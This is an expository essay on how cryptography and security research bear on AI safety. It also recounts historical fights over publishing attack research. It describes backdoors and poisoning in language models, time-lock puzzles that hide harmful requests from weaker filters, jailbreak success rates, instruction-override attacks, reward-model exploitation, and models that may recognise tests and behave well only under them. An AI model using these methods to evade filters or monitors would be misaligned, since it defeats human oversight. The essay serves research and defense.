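Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each answer, but gets 15 percent of questions wrong. An attacker may have made sure that 7 + 5 is one of them. To work out 7 + 5 indirectly, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 7 + 20 and 5 − 20. The answers are 27 and 85. He then asks for 27 + 85, which gives 12. None of these questions is the one the attacker corrupted, and the program is as likely to answer each one correctly as any random question. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats the process about 100 times with new random numbers and takes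 the most common result, that result will be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods remove backdoors from a model without anyone examining its weights. The guarantee holds however maliciously someone built the model, but only if the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a member of a class that includes small decision trees. Nobody has shown that recognizing faces or answering questions in English has such a simple structure, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

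The 2022 paper proposed a form of randomized smoothing as a defense against backdoors. This works only if the added noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will use can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for every input near the target input. The self-correcting method avoids this problem because it queries the model on random inputs from the whole input space.

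Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an attacker whose backdoor must work for a trigger that someone else picks at random. They found that defending against this attacker can be easier than learning the whole task. But defense becomes impossible if the model is complex enough to contain an obfuscated program, one scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can understand how it works.

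Most backdoors that researchers have put in language models come from poisoning, in which the attacker adds falsely labeled examples to the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that this method can't give an attacker the protection of a cryptographic key. The model has to learn the trigger rule from the poisoned examples, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn that way. A defender who trains another model on the same number of labeled examples can therefore learn any rule the attacker can install.

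Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a high number in a single secret position. After 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models recognized the trigger with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing.

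This helps defenders only if they have representative examples of the trigger, and having the weights doesn't automatically provide them. Kaneko found that an existing search method could supply good enough examples when the trigger combined a few phrases, but it often failed when there were nine or ten.

### Why a weak filter can miss a hidden request

Goldwasser published her proof about weak filters with Ball, Gluch and colleagues in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). It shows that for any varied source of harmless requests, there is a language model and a way to write harmful requests for it that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the harmless ones.

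The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a fixed amount of time, even with many computers working together. The usual version asks the solver to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so the solver can't divide up the work. The maker can take a shortcut because he knows the two secret primes, p and q, whose product is n. He replaces the exponent 2^t with its remainder after dividing by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and immediately calculates 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.

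In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a harmless text. The puzzle replaces the random numbers that a language model would use to choose the words, so the text reads like any other from the same source. This is the prisoners' problem again, with the filter as the warden. The filter would have to solve the puzzle to detect that the text contained anything, which would take longer than the filter can run. The model can run for long enough to recover the puzzle, solve it and answer the request.

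A model behaves like this only if it looks for puzzles. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that seemed only theoretical until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. In the later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they also argue that a filter supplied by an outsider who can't inspect the model should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. But the theorem doesn't prove that every existing chatbot's filter can be bypassed, so the success of Anthropic's filters doesn't contradict it.

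The filter in the theorem may also be much weaker than a real one. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model t steps and the filter t^ε, where ε is a constant below 1. If ε is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter gets a million. The puzzle determines whether the theorem covers a filter with, for example, a tenth of the model's computing power. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources a developer invests in safety "must match or exceed" those invested in capability, which goes further than they have proved.

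They also prove a result about filters that check a model's answers. A harmful answer can get past even a filter with more computing power than the model if the harm becomes clear only to someone who spends far longer on the answer. They give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. However, the proof relies on a measure of harm that they constructed to make it work. Real filters mostly look for things that are easier to recognize, such as instructions for making a weapon.

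A filter could also reword each request before passing it on. Ball and colleagues proved that a hidden request can survive any type of edit that some watermark can survive. Known text watermarks often don't survive thorough rewording, so the theorem doesn't rule out this defense if the filter can reword requests thoroughly without changing what honest users are asking.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) derives a limit on chatbot filters without any cryptographic assumption. It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. No filter can therefore correctly judge every program that a chatbot might write, though this doesn't rule out filters that make very few mistakes.

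### Do real attackers need cryptography?

Attackers have so far had easier options than time-lock puzzles. Ball and colleagues tried 1,097 known jailbreaks on two small, freely available filters. Without any added disguise, 34 percent got past one filter and 79 percent got past the other. Disguising the requests with simple codes raised those rates to as high as 88 and 92 percent. These codes were far simpler than a time-lock puzzle, but they exploited the same gap in computing power between the filter and the model.

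Cryptographic backdoors also require more access than most attackers have. Kaneko sorted the known ones by how the attacker installs them, and every one requires control over the model's weights, its design or the random numbers used in its training. An outsider who can only add pages to the web therefore couldn't install any of them.

Building cryptography into a network is also difficult. *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* shows that a block cipher built in the natural way from ReLU neurons is easy to break. The cipher's designers assumed that every input would be a 0 or a 1, but an attacker can give a network any number in between. Constructions based on obfuscation avoid some of the limits of the 2022 backdoors, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical.

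The company that trains a model has all the access it needs, so the backdoor proofs matter most to customers and regulators who have to trust a model someone else trained. Ball and colleagues recommend giving government auditors access to models' weights, since an external filter may not be enough. The backdoor proofs show that for some networks, access to the weights may not be enough either. Auditors would also have to check how the company trained the model, including where it got its random numbers.

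## How far does the comparison between codebreaking and AI safety hold?

Chatbot filters and watermarks, like ciphers, have opponents from the day they are first used, so few people object to testing them as a codebreaker would. The comparison is more disputed for alignment. Nobody is trying to make a model turn out badly while its developers train it, so some researchers doubt that a cryptographer's habits are useful there. Others accept the comparison but complain that AI researchers have adopted the attacks without the exact goals that made attacks on ciphers informative.

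### Why a search can be as dangerous as an enemy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for the comparison in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017). In this dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist, the expert starts with the familiar point that random testing can miss rare failures that a skilled attacker would find.

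The expert adds that a system is in danger whenever some process searches for rare states instead of coming across them by accident, and that this matters more than whether there is an enemy. An AI that looks for ways to reach a goal is also searching, so Yudkowsky thinks the argument applies even if nobody means any harm.

He also distinguishes the security mindset from what he calls ordinary paranoia. A paranoid programmer worried about someone stealing a file of passwords hides the file, encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Even if the programmer uses seven keys in seven places, an attacker who can read one hidden file can probably read the others. A better solution is to store only a hash of each password. The computer can still check what a user types by hashing it, but the file contains no passwords to steal, so the defense no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

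Yudkowsky wants AI designers to remove assumptions in the same way. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve dangerously fast overnight, he answered that a designer shouldn't have to guess. He argued that the system should stop after a set amount of improvement until a person has checked it, and should use only methods that someone has already approved. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that this mindset matters most for very new kinds of system, because their designers have no established practices to follow.

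MIRI trained its recruits by asking them to write a simple program that would do something useful on an imaginary computer with unlimited processing power or, if they couldn't, one that would destroy the world. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would actually do.

Paul Christiano gave a more practical reason in a 2016 essay on security and alignment. He argued that the two fields have the same problems, because an AI in the real world has to behave well even when someone tampers with its inputs or rewards. He also expected that if a serious failure could arise by itself, an attacker would probably cause it first. If so, attacks give alignment researchers early warning, much as breaks of shortened ciphers do for cryptographers. But some security problems, such as the theft of a model's weights, are not alignment problems, because they don't change how the model behaves.

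### Safety as a late addition

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws its comparisons from security's failures. Developers train a language model to predict text, and only then fine-tune it, or train it further, to refuse harmful requests. The paper likens this to the internet's routing system, which networks use to tell one another where to send data. That system was designed without security, so a dishonest network can announce a false route and receive traffic meant for others. Replacing the whole system now would be very expensive. Fine-tuning also comes late, when the model can already respond to far more inputs than the safety examples cover, so a harmful request in another language or a simple code may get through.

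They also draw a comparison with buffer overflows and similar memory errors, which let an attacker's data take control of a program. After decades of repairs, these errors still make up about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting solutions are to prove the code correct or to use a programming language that rules out such errors. Language models have a similar weakness because they receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream. Williams-King and colleagues report that telling OpenAI's models to ignore their earlier instructions worked as an attack for 22 months.

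They also want stronger guarantees where a failure would be catastrophic. Ordinary professional software has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. NASA spends about $30 million a year to keep one 400,000-line program down to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in total. At the ordinary rate, the program would have 6,000 to 20,000.

In January 2025 Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until someone built more principled defenses. This now looks too pessimistic about defenses added after a model is built. Anthropic's filters, for example, have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find without a redesign of the underlying model, but they haven't ended jailbreaks, just as repairs haven't ended memory errors.

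### Does a model in training have an adversary?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison for the central part of alignment, which is training AIs to have good values. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that machine learning is unlike security or any other field. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a network with little loss of performance, and can combine the weight changes from separate training runs into a model that is good at several tasks. By contrast, reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol would usually produce nonsense or, worse, a serious security flaw.

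Pope doubts that Yudkowsky's intuitions about what is difficult apply to such a field. His example is generative adversarial networks, a method of training image generators. Yudkowsky assumed the method couldn't have worked on the first try, but its inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said it had, in less than a day.

The examples show only that networks tolerate many careless changes. Adversarial examples are evidence that networks often fail when someone chooses the changes to do damage.

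Pope's stronger argument is that training doesn't involve an adversary. Attackers adapt to security measures, so one that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a training method, so one that produces good values 99 percent of the time will go on doing so. Users do attack finished models, but ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. Pope adds that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children. He also doesn't think that good values require perfect resistance to attack. Enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, but decent people try to stay out of such situations, and an AI could do the same.

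Even if training has no adversary, a method that works 99 percent of the time may not be enough. If developers used it on 100 models and the failures were independent, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one bad model.

Pope accepts that a badly trained AI could become an adversary. In the comments on his post, he agreed with a critic that the security mindset would then be appropriate, and the critic agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone. They still disagreed about how easily ordinary training could produce such an AI. The critic argued that training searches for a program that scores well, so the result depends on what the developers choose to score. He also pointed out that parents of small children do childproof their homes. In a brief reply, Yudkowsky said that he found the post long and thought it odd to criticize an unscripted podcast instead of his more careful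 writing.

The research organization FAR.AI gives a better answer to Pope. Developers often train a model using a second model that scores the first model's answers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that the main model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring model, and that the "adversary" could be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as ordinary gradient descent.

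Suppose the helper gives top marks to one bad answer in a million. A random check of 1,000 answers would almost certainly miss these mistakes. A training run that produces ten million answers will include about ten of them, and each will make the model more likely to answer that way again. Pope is right that training doesn't deliberately work against its safeguards, but it does reward bad answers that the helper scores too highly. His 99 percent therefore holds only if the failures are accidents that training doesn't reward.

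Some researchers expect companies to solve such problems as they make AI useful. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, who agreed that it would be easy to build a coffee-fetching machine that didn't share human values but asked why anyone would build one. Companies have sold useful software that memory errors made insecure for decades, which is a reason to doubt that expectation.

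In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gave alignment researchers another reason to study attacks, which is that an attacker is a good way to estimate the worst case. If someone trying hard can't get a model to deceive its users, the model won't start doing so by chance. But an attacker's success doesn't show that the model would ever misbehave without an attacker. The argument also covers only accidental misbehavior. Williams-King and colleagues note that malware often behaves harmlessly when it detects that an analyst is running it on a simulated computer. A model that recognized tests in the same way could pass them all and still be dangerous.

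Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object more generally that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue from parables and analogies rather than from evidence. The three have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say their work will destroy the world. But they are right that a comparison with security does not by itself prove anything about AI. FAR.AI's argument is more useful than most because researchers can test it by checking whether a model's scores keep rising while its answers get worse.

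### Cryptography before Shannon

Carlini's table of what each field counts as secure came from the computer scientist David Evans, whom Carlini credits in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. Evans's earlier version gives the probability that an attack succeeds. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if that probability is 2^-127 when the designers promised at most 2^-128. For a machine-learning defense, the promised limit is 2^-1, or one in two, and the defense counts as broken at 2^0, or certainty.

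In both cases the break doubles the attacker's chances, but those chances start very far apart. An attacker who succeeds half the time has a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Against the cipher, a billion tries every second since the universe began would give an attacker about one chance in 800 billion. Cryptographers can treat a small loss of security as an early warning because a cipher can lose much more before anyone is in danger. AI developers don't have that margin. Even in the 2026 tests where attacks on chatbots succeeded only about 1 percent of the time, the success rate was roughly 2^-7.

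In the same talk, Carlini asked whether his field had reached the stage cryptography was at in the 1990s. He thought it was further back and concluded, "We are crypto pre-Shannon." One reason was the scale. To explain the other, he showed altered pictures with their measured distance from the original, including two at the same distance. He apparently meant that this distance doesn't determine how similar two pictures look to a person. Researchers who rely on it are therefore not measuring quite what they care about.

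Shannon gave cryptographers a precise goal by defining a cipher as perfectly secret if seeing the encrypted text doesn't change the probability of any possible message. Later cryptographers found hard problems to base their security proofs on.

AI defenses mostly lack both a precise definition of a successful attack and a hard problem that attackers must solve. Carlini told alignment researchers that he didn't know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Nobody has identified a computational problem that every jailbreaker would have to solve, either. When cryptographers have applied hard problems to AI models, the results have often helped attackers, as with undetectable backdoors and requests locked inside puzzles.

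In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that cipher designers had needed less than six years to produce AES, which he called "basically perfect." After more than six years, AI researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. The comparison is a little generous to the cipher designers, who had been studying DES for two decades by the time Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, appeared. But AI researchers had an advantage that surprised Carlini as a security specialist. Gradient descent can, in principle, find an image classifier's mistakes, whereas nobody can automatically find all the bugs in an ordinary program.

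Designers have still misused attacks when testing their own defenses. Carlini described a defense from a leading security conference whose creators' own attack raised the model's accuracy to nearly 100 percent. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, so he changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to about 5 percent.

### Whom are the defenses meant to stop?

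Some of the sharpest criticism of attack research has come from people who do it. In 2018 Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues reviewed the work on adversarial examples and questioned its threat models. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) summarizes their argument. Most papers assumed an attacker who had to keep his changes too small to notice, but Gilmer and his colleagues were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability." An attacker can hang a branch in front of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it, or cover a license plate with mud.

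Real attackers usually have looser limits. A spammer can misspell words as long as customers still understand them, and a pirate can crop a film as long as people will still watch it. A thief unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face doesn't have to preserve anything. Defenses against tiny pixel changes don't stop these attackers, and they lower accuracy on ordinary images. In one experiment, choosing the worst of ten random shifts and rotations cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 72 percent. Herley had made a similar complaint about watermark benchmarks.

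Gilmer and his colleagues recommended starting from an actual attacker, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. They also suggested listing the kinds of change that leave a picture's content intact and keeping some out of training, so that researchers could test whether a defense works against new kinds of change.

Researchers studying tiny pixel changes agreed on what the attacker could do and what counted as success. The value of that agreement became clearer when the field moved on to chatbots. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider resistance to such pixel changes necessary but not sufficient for security. They argue that the field has moved to much vaguer problems without solving this simple one, and that another decade of work may achieve little.

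Much of the difficulty is in defining the problem. "Harmful" has no exact meaning, and an attacker may type anything. An attacker who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful sentence he wrote gets a harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Searching for the strongest attack is harder too, and in early 2025 people were still better at it than programs.

Scoring the results is also a problem. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A designer could also build the same judge into a defense and block every answer it flags. The defense would then get a perfect score, no matter how many harmful answers the judge missed. Companies also update their chatbots without announcing it, so researchers can't be sure that they are repeating an earlier test on the same system.

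Rando and colleagues report that some disagree with this view. An image classifier must answer "cat" when there is a cat, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the context. Stopping jailbreaks might therefore be simpler than defending an image classifier. The success of Anthropic's filters, which cover a few closely defined subjects, gives this argument some support, but less for harms that depend on who is asking and why.

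### Which attack papers are still worth writing

Javier Rando, who led that paper while at ETH Zurich, made a more pointed complaint two months later in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*. He compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to get the best score on a fixed set of photographs. He writes that most jailbreak papers look the same and that another way to get a forbidden answer teaches little about the security of language models. He wants researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability instead.

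Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for publishing an attack and want each paper to state which one applies. The attack may reveal a real danger, which can make it valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. Or it may advance scientific understanding, which usually requires a narrow problem with fixed rules, so that other researchers can compare results and build on them. In 2022, Carlini asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and then called for more attacks on systems that people actually use.

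An attack can also show that a type of test is unreliable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi et al. (2025) studied safeguards meant to survive an attacker who has a model's weights and can retrain it. They found that tests of these safeguards easily make them look more durable than they are. They advise designers to claim protection only against a limited, clearly described attacker, which gives the next attacker a specific claim to refute.

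The history of ciphers supports these standards, because the attacks on FEAL mattered mainly for the general methods they led to. Few jailbreaks have given chatbot designers comparable methods. The designers usually learn that one more request gets through, and they can block it without finding out how many others would.

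## Who decided whether attacks could be published before AI?

AI researchers argue about which attacks are worth publishing, but in the older fields government agencies and companies sometimes tried to stop publication altogether. American cryptographers clashed with the National Security Agency in the late 1970s, and watermarking researchers with the music industry in 2001. People who found flaws in software argued with the companies that sold it for more than a decade. In all three disputes, researchers kept the freedom to publish, mostly through negotiation, publicity and custom rather than court rulings.

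### The NSA and academic cryptography

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that talks at a cryptography symposium it was planning at Cornell University might break the law on arms exports. The United States classed encryption devices as munitions, and its rules on technical information were so broad that a talk with foreigners in the audience could count as an export. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that month, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

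Some of the disputed work concerned public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had introduced in 1976. A university lawyer advised Hellman that publishing such research was not in itself illegal, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*. But Pierce (1984) reports in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that Stanford also warned a graduate student that it might not pay for his legal defense, though it would pay for a professor's. Professors therefore presented some of the students' papers. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action.

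In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get approval before publishing their own ideas about cryptography. The advice was not binding, and the rules stayed in place.

The government had a clearer legal power over inventions. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, who taught there. About six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons or end date and didn't say how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler.

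Both orders caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew Davida's in June 1978 and the other that October. The university could have formally argued that the material was already too widely known to be secret, but *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) reports that it didn't. Other efforts by its administrators had apparently been enough.

### Inman's case for restraint

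Davida's device protected messages, but the NSA also worried about research on attacking them. A new cipher might give foreign governments encryption that the agency couldn't break. A new attack might show those governments that their ciphers were weak, and they would then replace them. That worry had already led IBM and the NSA to keep differential cryptanalysis secret. Either kind of research might also help someone break American codes. The agency was still using some equipment from soon after the Second World War and was designing codes to last until 2030, so a discovery published in 1980 could endanger machines that would be in service for decades.

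Hellman answered that weak commercial encryption also threatened national security, because computers could make mass surveillance easy. According to Stanford Magazine, he had tried to avoid causing trouble by asking NSA staff which areas of research he should stay away from, but they had refused to tell him. The agency wanted researchers to avoid dangerous subjects, but it thought that even listing them would reveal too much.

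Inman's staff first drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict publication for up to five years, with prison terms for people who disobeyed, but it had almost no chance in Congress. Inman then tried persuasion. At Berkeley he made no progress with a hostile group of professors for an hour, until a vice chancellor asked them what they would do if Inman was telling the truth, and they began to discuss compromises. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He asked for a dialogue with researchers but said the government might sometimes have to impose restrictions.

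### How voluntary review worked

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member study group in 1980. It included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The members didn't seek security clearances, so they had to assume that some secrecy was needed. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary.

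In 1981 they recommended a voluntary system. The NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. It would return the papers promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, the author and the journal could publish whatever they liked. Hellman voted for the plan. Davida, the only member who opposed it, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be the first step toward a compulsory one.

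Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through the NSA's review system by 1982. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and it reached an agreement with the researchers in both cases. But in 1984 Pierce said the system had failed because most researchers were ignoring it. That is hard to reconcile with Wallerstein's count, since the whole field was publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. Some researchers, though, may have taken part only because their universities expected it. MIT, for example, already sent all its cryptography research to the NSA when it asked other experts for comment.

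Pierce was right that a voluntary system couldn't guarantee that the NSA would see everything. The agency itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper with a radical new discovery would slip through. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the agency had asked for few changes and that the system seemed to have done no lasting harm to academic research. The NSA even helped Adi Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from one of his patent applications.

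The system was still officially in effect in 1996, and there seems to be no record of anyone abolishing it. It fell out of use because the field grew too large for it. In 1982 cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and only one agency understood their work. As the subject spread to companies and other countries, many authors had no reason to consult the NSA, and anyone with a network connection could publish a paper.

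A 1989 case involving Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, showed how little the NSA could do to stop publication. Merkle's employer, Xerox, submitted his paper on new ciphers for review, and agreed not to publish it when the NSA asked. But an outside reader had already passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Inman later changed his mind too. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he would now have been more interested in how quickly researchers could make their encryption available.

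### The music industry's challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to break six technologies it was considering for protecting recordings. Four were watermarks. For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. They had about three weeks to make the mark in the second song undetectable without spoiling the sound. SDMI didn't tell them how the marks worked, but they could send their attempts to an automatic testing system.

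Edward Felten of Princeton led a team that entered SDMI's challenge. Its members included Scott Craver, who later helped win the first BOWS contest. SDMI offered a small cash prize, but winners had to sign away the right to discuss their findings, so the team gave up the prize. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports that SDMI's testing system accepted the team's attacks on all four watermarks.

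They learned much of what they needed by comparing the two versions of the first song. One watermark consisted of faint echoes in a pattern that repeated about three times a second, and once they recognized the method, they found a patent that described it. Another added short bursts of sound around one frequency, so raising or lowering the music by about a quarter tone moved the bursts away from the frequency the detector apparently checked. They beat a third by stretching and squeezing the recording in time, which shifted it by at most about 0.6 milliseconds. StirMark had exposed the same problem of misalignment earlier.

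The Register (2000) reported that entrants who passed the automatic test then had to attack further recordings without a testing system to tell them whether they had succeeded. This left SDMI to judge the results. But Craver and colleagues had already shown that people outside the industry could work out how the marks were hidden with less information than a real pirate would have.

### Felten's case

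The team's paper was due to appear at a workshop on information hiding on 26 April 2001. Felten sent a copy to the chief executive of Verance, the company behind the echo watermark, on 31 March. Within days Verance threatened legal action, and on 9 April the music industry did too. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) asked Felten to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. Matthew Oppenheim, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and SDMI's secretary, sent copies of his letter to Princeton and to the Naval Research Laboratory, where the workshop's program chair worked.

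Oppenheim gave two main reasons. First, Verance's mark was already on DVD-Audio discs, so publishing a way to remove it could lead to illegal copying. Second, the contest's terms allowed people to attack only the sample recordings, and only for the contest. He argued that publishing a method of attack went beyond those terms and could violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law against bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works or supplying the means to do so. He acknowledged that the researchers meant no harm and offered to discuss how they could share the academic parts of their work.

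The organizers feared a lawsuit, and Felten withdrew the talk. In June he, his colleagues and the computing association USENIX sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US attorney general, asking a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The industry then promised not to sue over the paper, and Craver presented it at a USENIX conference in August. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory because he expected the industry to continue its efforts.

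The court never ruled on whether the law could stop scientists from publishing such a paper. The Department of Justice (2001) argued that the mere possibility of prosecution didn't give the court a case to decide, and in November the judge dismissed the suit. *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains that the team didn't appeal because the government had stated in court that the DMCA didn't apply to scientists studying access controls, and the RIAA now said it had wanted Felten to publish. EFF represented the researchers, so it had an interest in presenting these assurances as a success.

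The case made it awkward for the music industry to threaten academics again, but it gave academics no ruling to rely on against anyone else. The DMCA has an exemption for encryption research, but EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case* argued that the exemption was too narrow because it called for researchers to seek permission first, discouraged open publication on the web and didn't cover tools for getting around copy controls.

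In August 2001 Niels Ferguson, who had helped design the Twofish cipher, announced that he had broken HDCP, a system for protecting digital video, but would not publish his attack for fear of the DMCA. A group that included David Wagner published its own attack on HDCP that November. Ferguson's silence did not remove the flaw and only kept his analysis from other researchers.

### Secrecy and full disclosure in software

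Software companies had a better argument than the music industry for asking researchers to delay publication, because they could often repair a flaw after selling the product. In 1988 a self-spreading program written by a graduate student disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The Pentagon responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where people could report security flaws. CERT passed the reports to the software's makers and usually published nothing until a fix was ready.

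This protected users from attackers who didn't yet know about a flaw, but it left the timing to the company. Researchers complained that some companies took months or years to fix flaws, or never fixed them. Many turned to full disclosure, in which the finder publishes all the details of a flaw, often with a working attack, whether or not the company has fixed it. The mailing list Bugtraq, founded in 1993, became the main place to do this. Its users argued that criminals might already know about a flaw, that computer owners could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that only embarrassment reliably made companies act.

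Companies saw publishing working attacks as reckless. In a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp of Microsoft argued that people who did so were giving instructions to the people who wrote that year's damaging computer worms. He accepted research on flaws and telling the public that they existed, but wanted researchers to leave out the instructions. Supporters of full disclosure replied that a company could easily dismiss a flaw as theoretical if nobody had shown a working attack.

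### Deadlines

CERT had already adopted a compromise in October 2000, when it began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not there was a fix. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair was unusually difficult. This practice is now called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company first and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay, so the company has time to make a repair but can't postpone publication indefinitely by doing nothing.

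In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, and gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. In January 2015 the team kept to this deadline and published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that Google was putting a rigid rule ahead of customers' safety. The following month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that had a fix scheduled. Since 2021 it has also usually waited another 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

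The best evidence that publication speeds up fixes comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The study used records from CERT and the security company SecurityFocus to compare how quickly companies released fixes before and after a flaw became public. Publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. If a company had a 2 percent chance of releasing a fix each day, for example, publication would raise this to nearly 5 percent and cut the average wait from 50 days to a little over 20.

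Project Zero's figures fit this result. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws the team reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Of the 376 flaws reported under the 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021, companies had fixed 351 and declined to fix 14. But the same deadline applied throughout those years, so it can't by itself explain why repairs became faster. Companies may also hurry more for Google than for an unknown researcher. Arora's figures measure the effect of publication itself, so neither set shows whether 90 days works better than 45.

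### What made these rules workable

Coordinated disclosure requires someone who can fix the flaw and wants to. But the NSA wanted to prevent foreign governments from fixing their ciphers, which they could do once an academic published a weakness, so waiting 90 days would not have helped. Researchers tolerated the NSA's review because the agency objected to very few papers and read them while journals were reviewing them, so most authors lost no time.

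Verance was easy to identify, and Felten gave it almost four weeks' notice, but it could not change the watermark on discs that people had already bought. It therefore had little to gain from a temporary delay, so Oppenheim's letter set no date after which the team could publish in full. Davida's secrecy order had no expiry date either. Software companies accepted deadlines more readily because they could use the time to fix their products.

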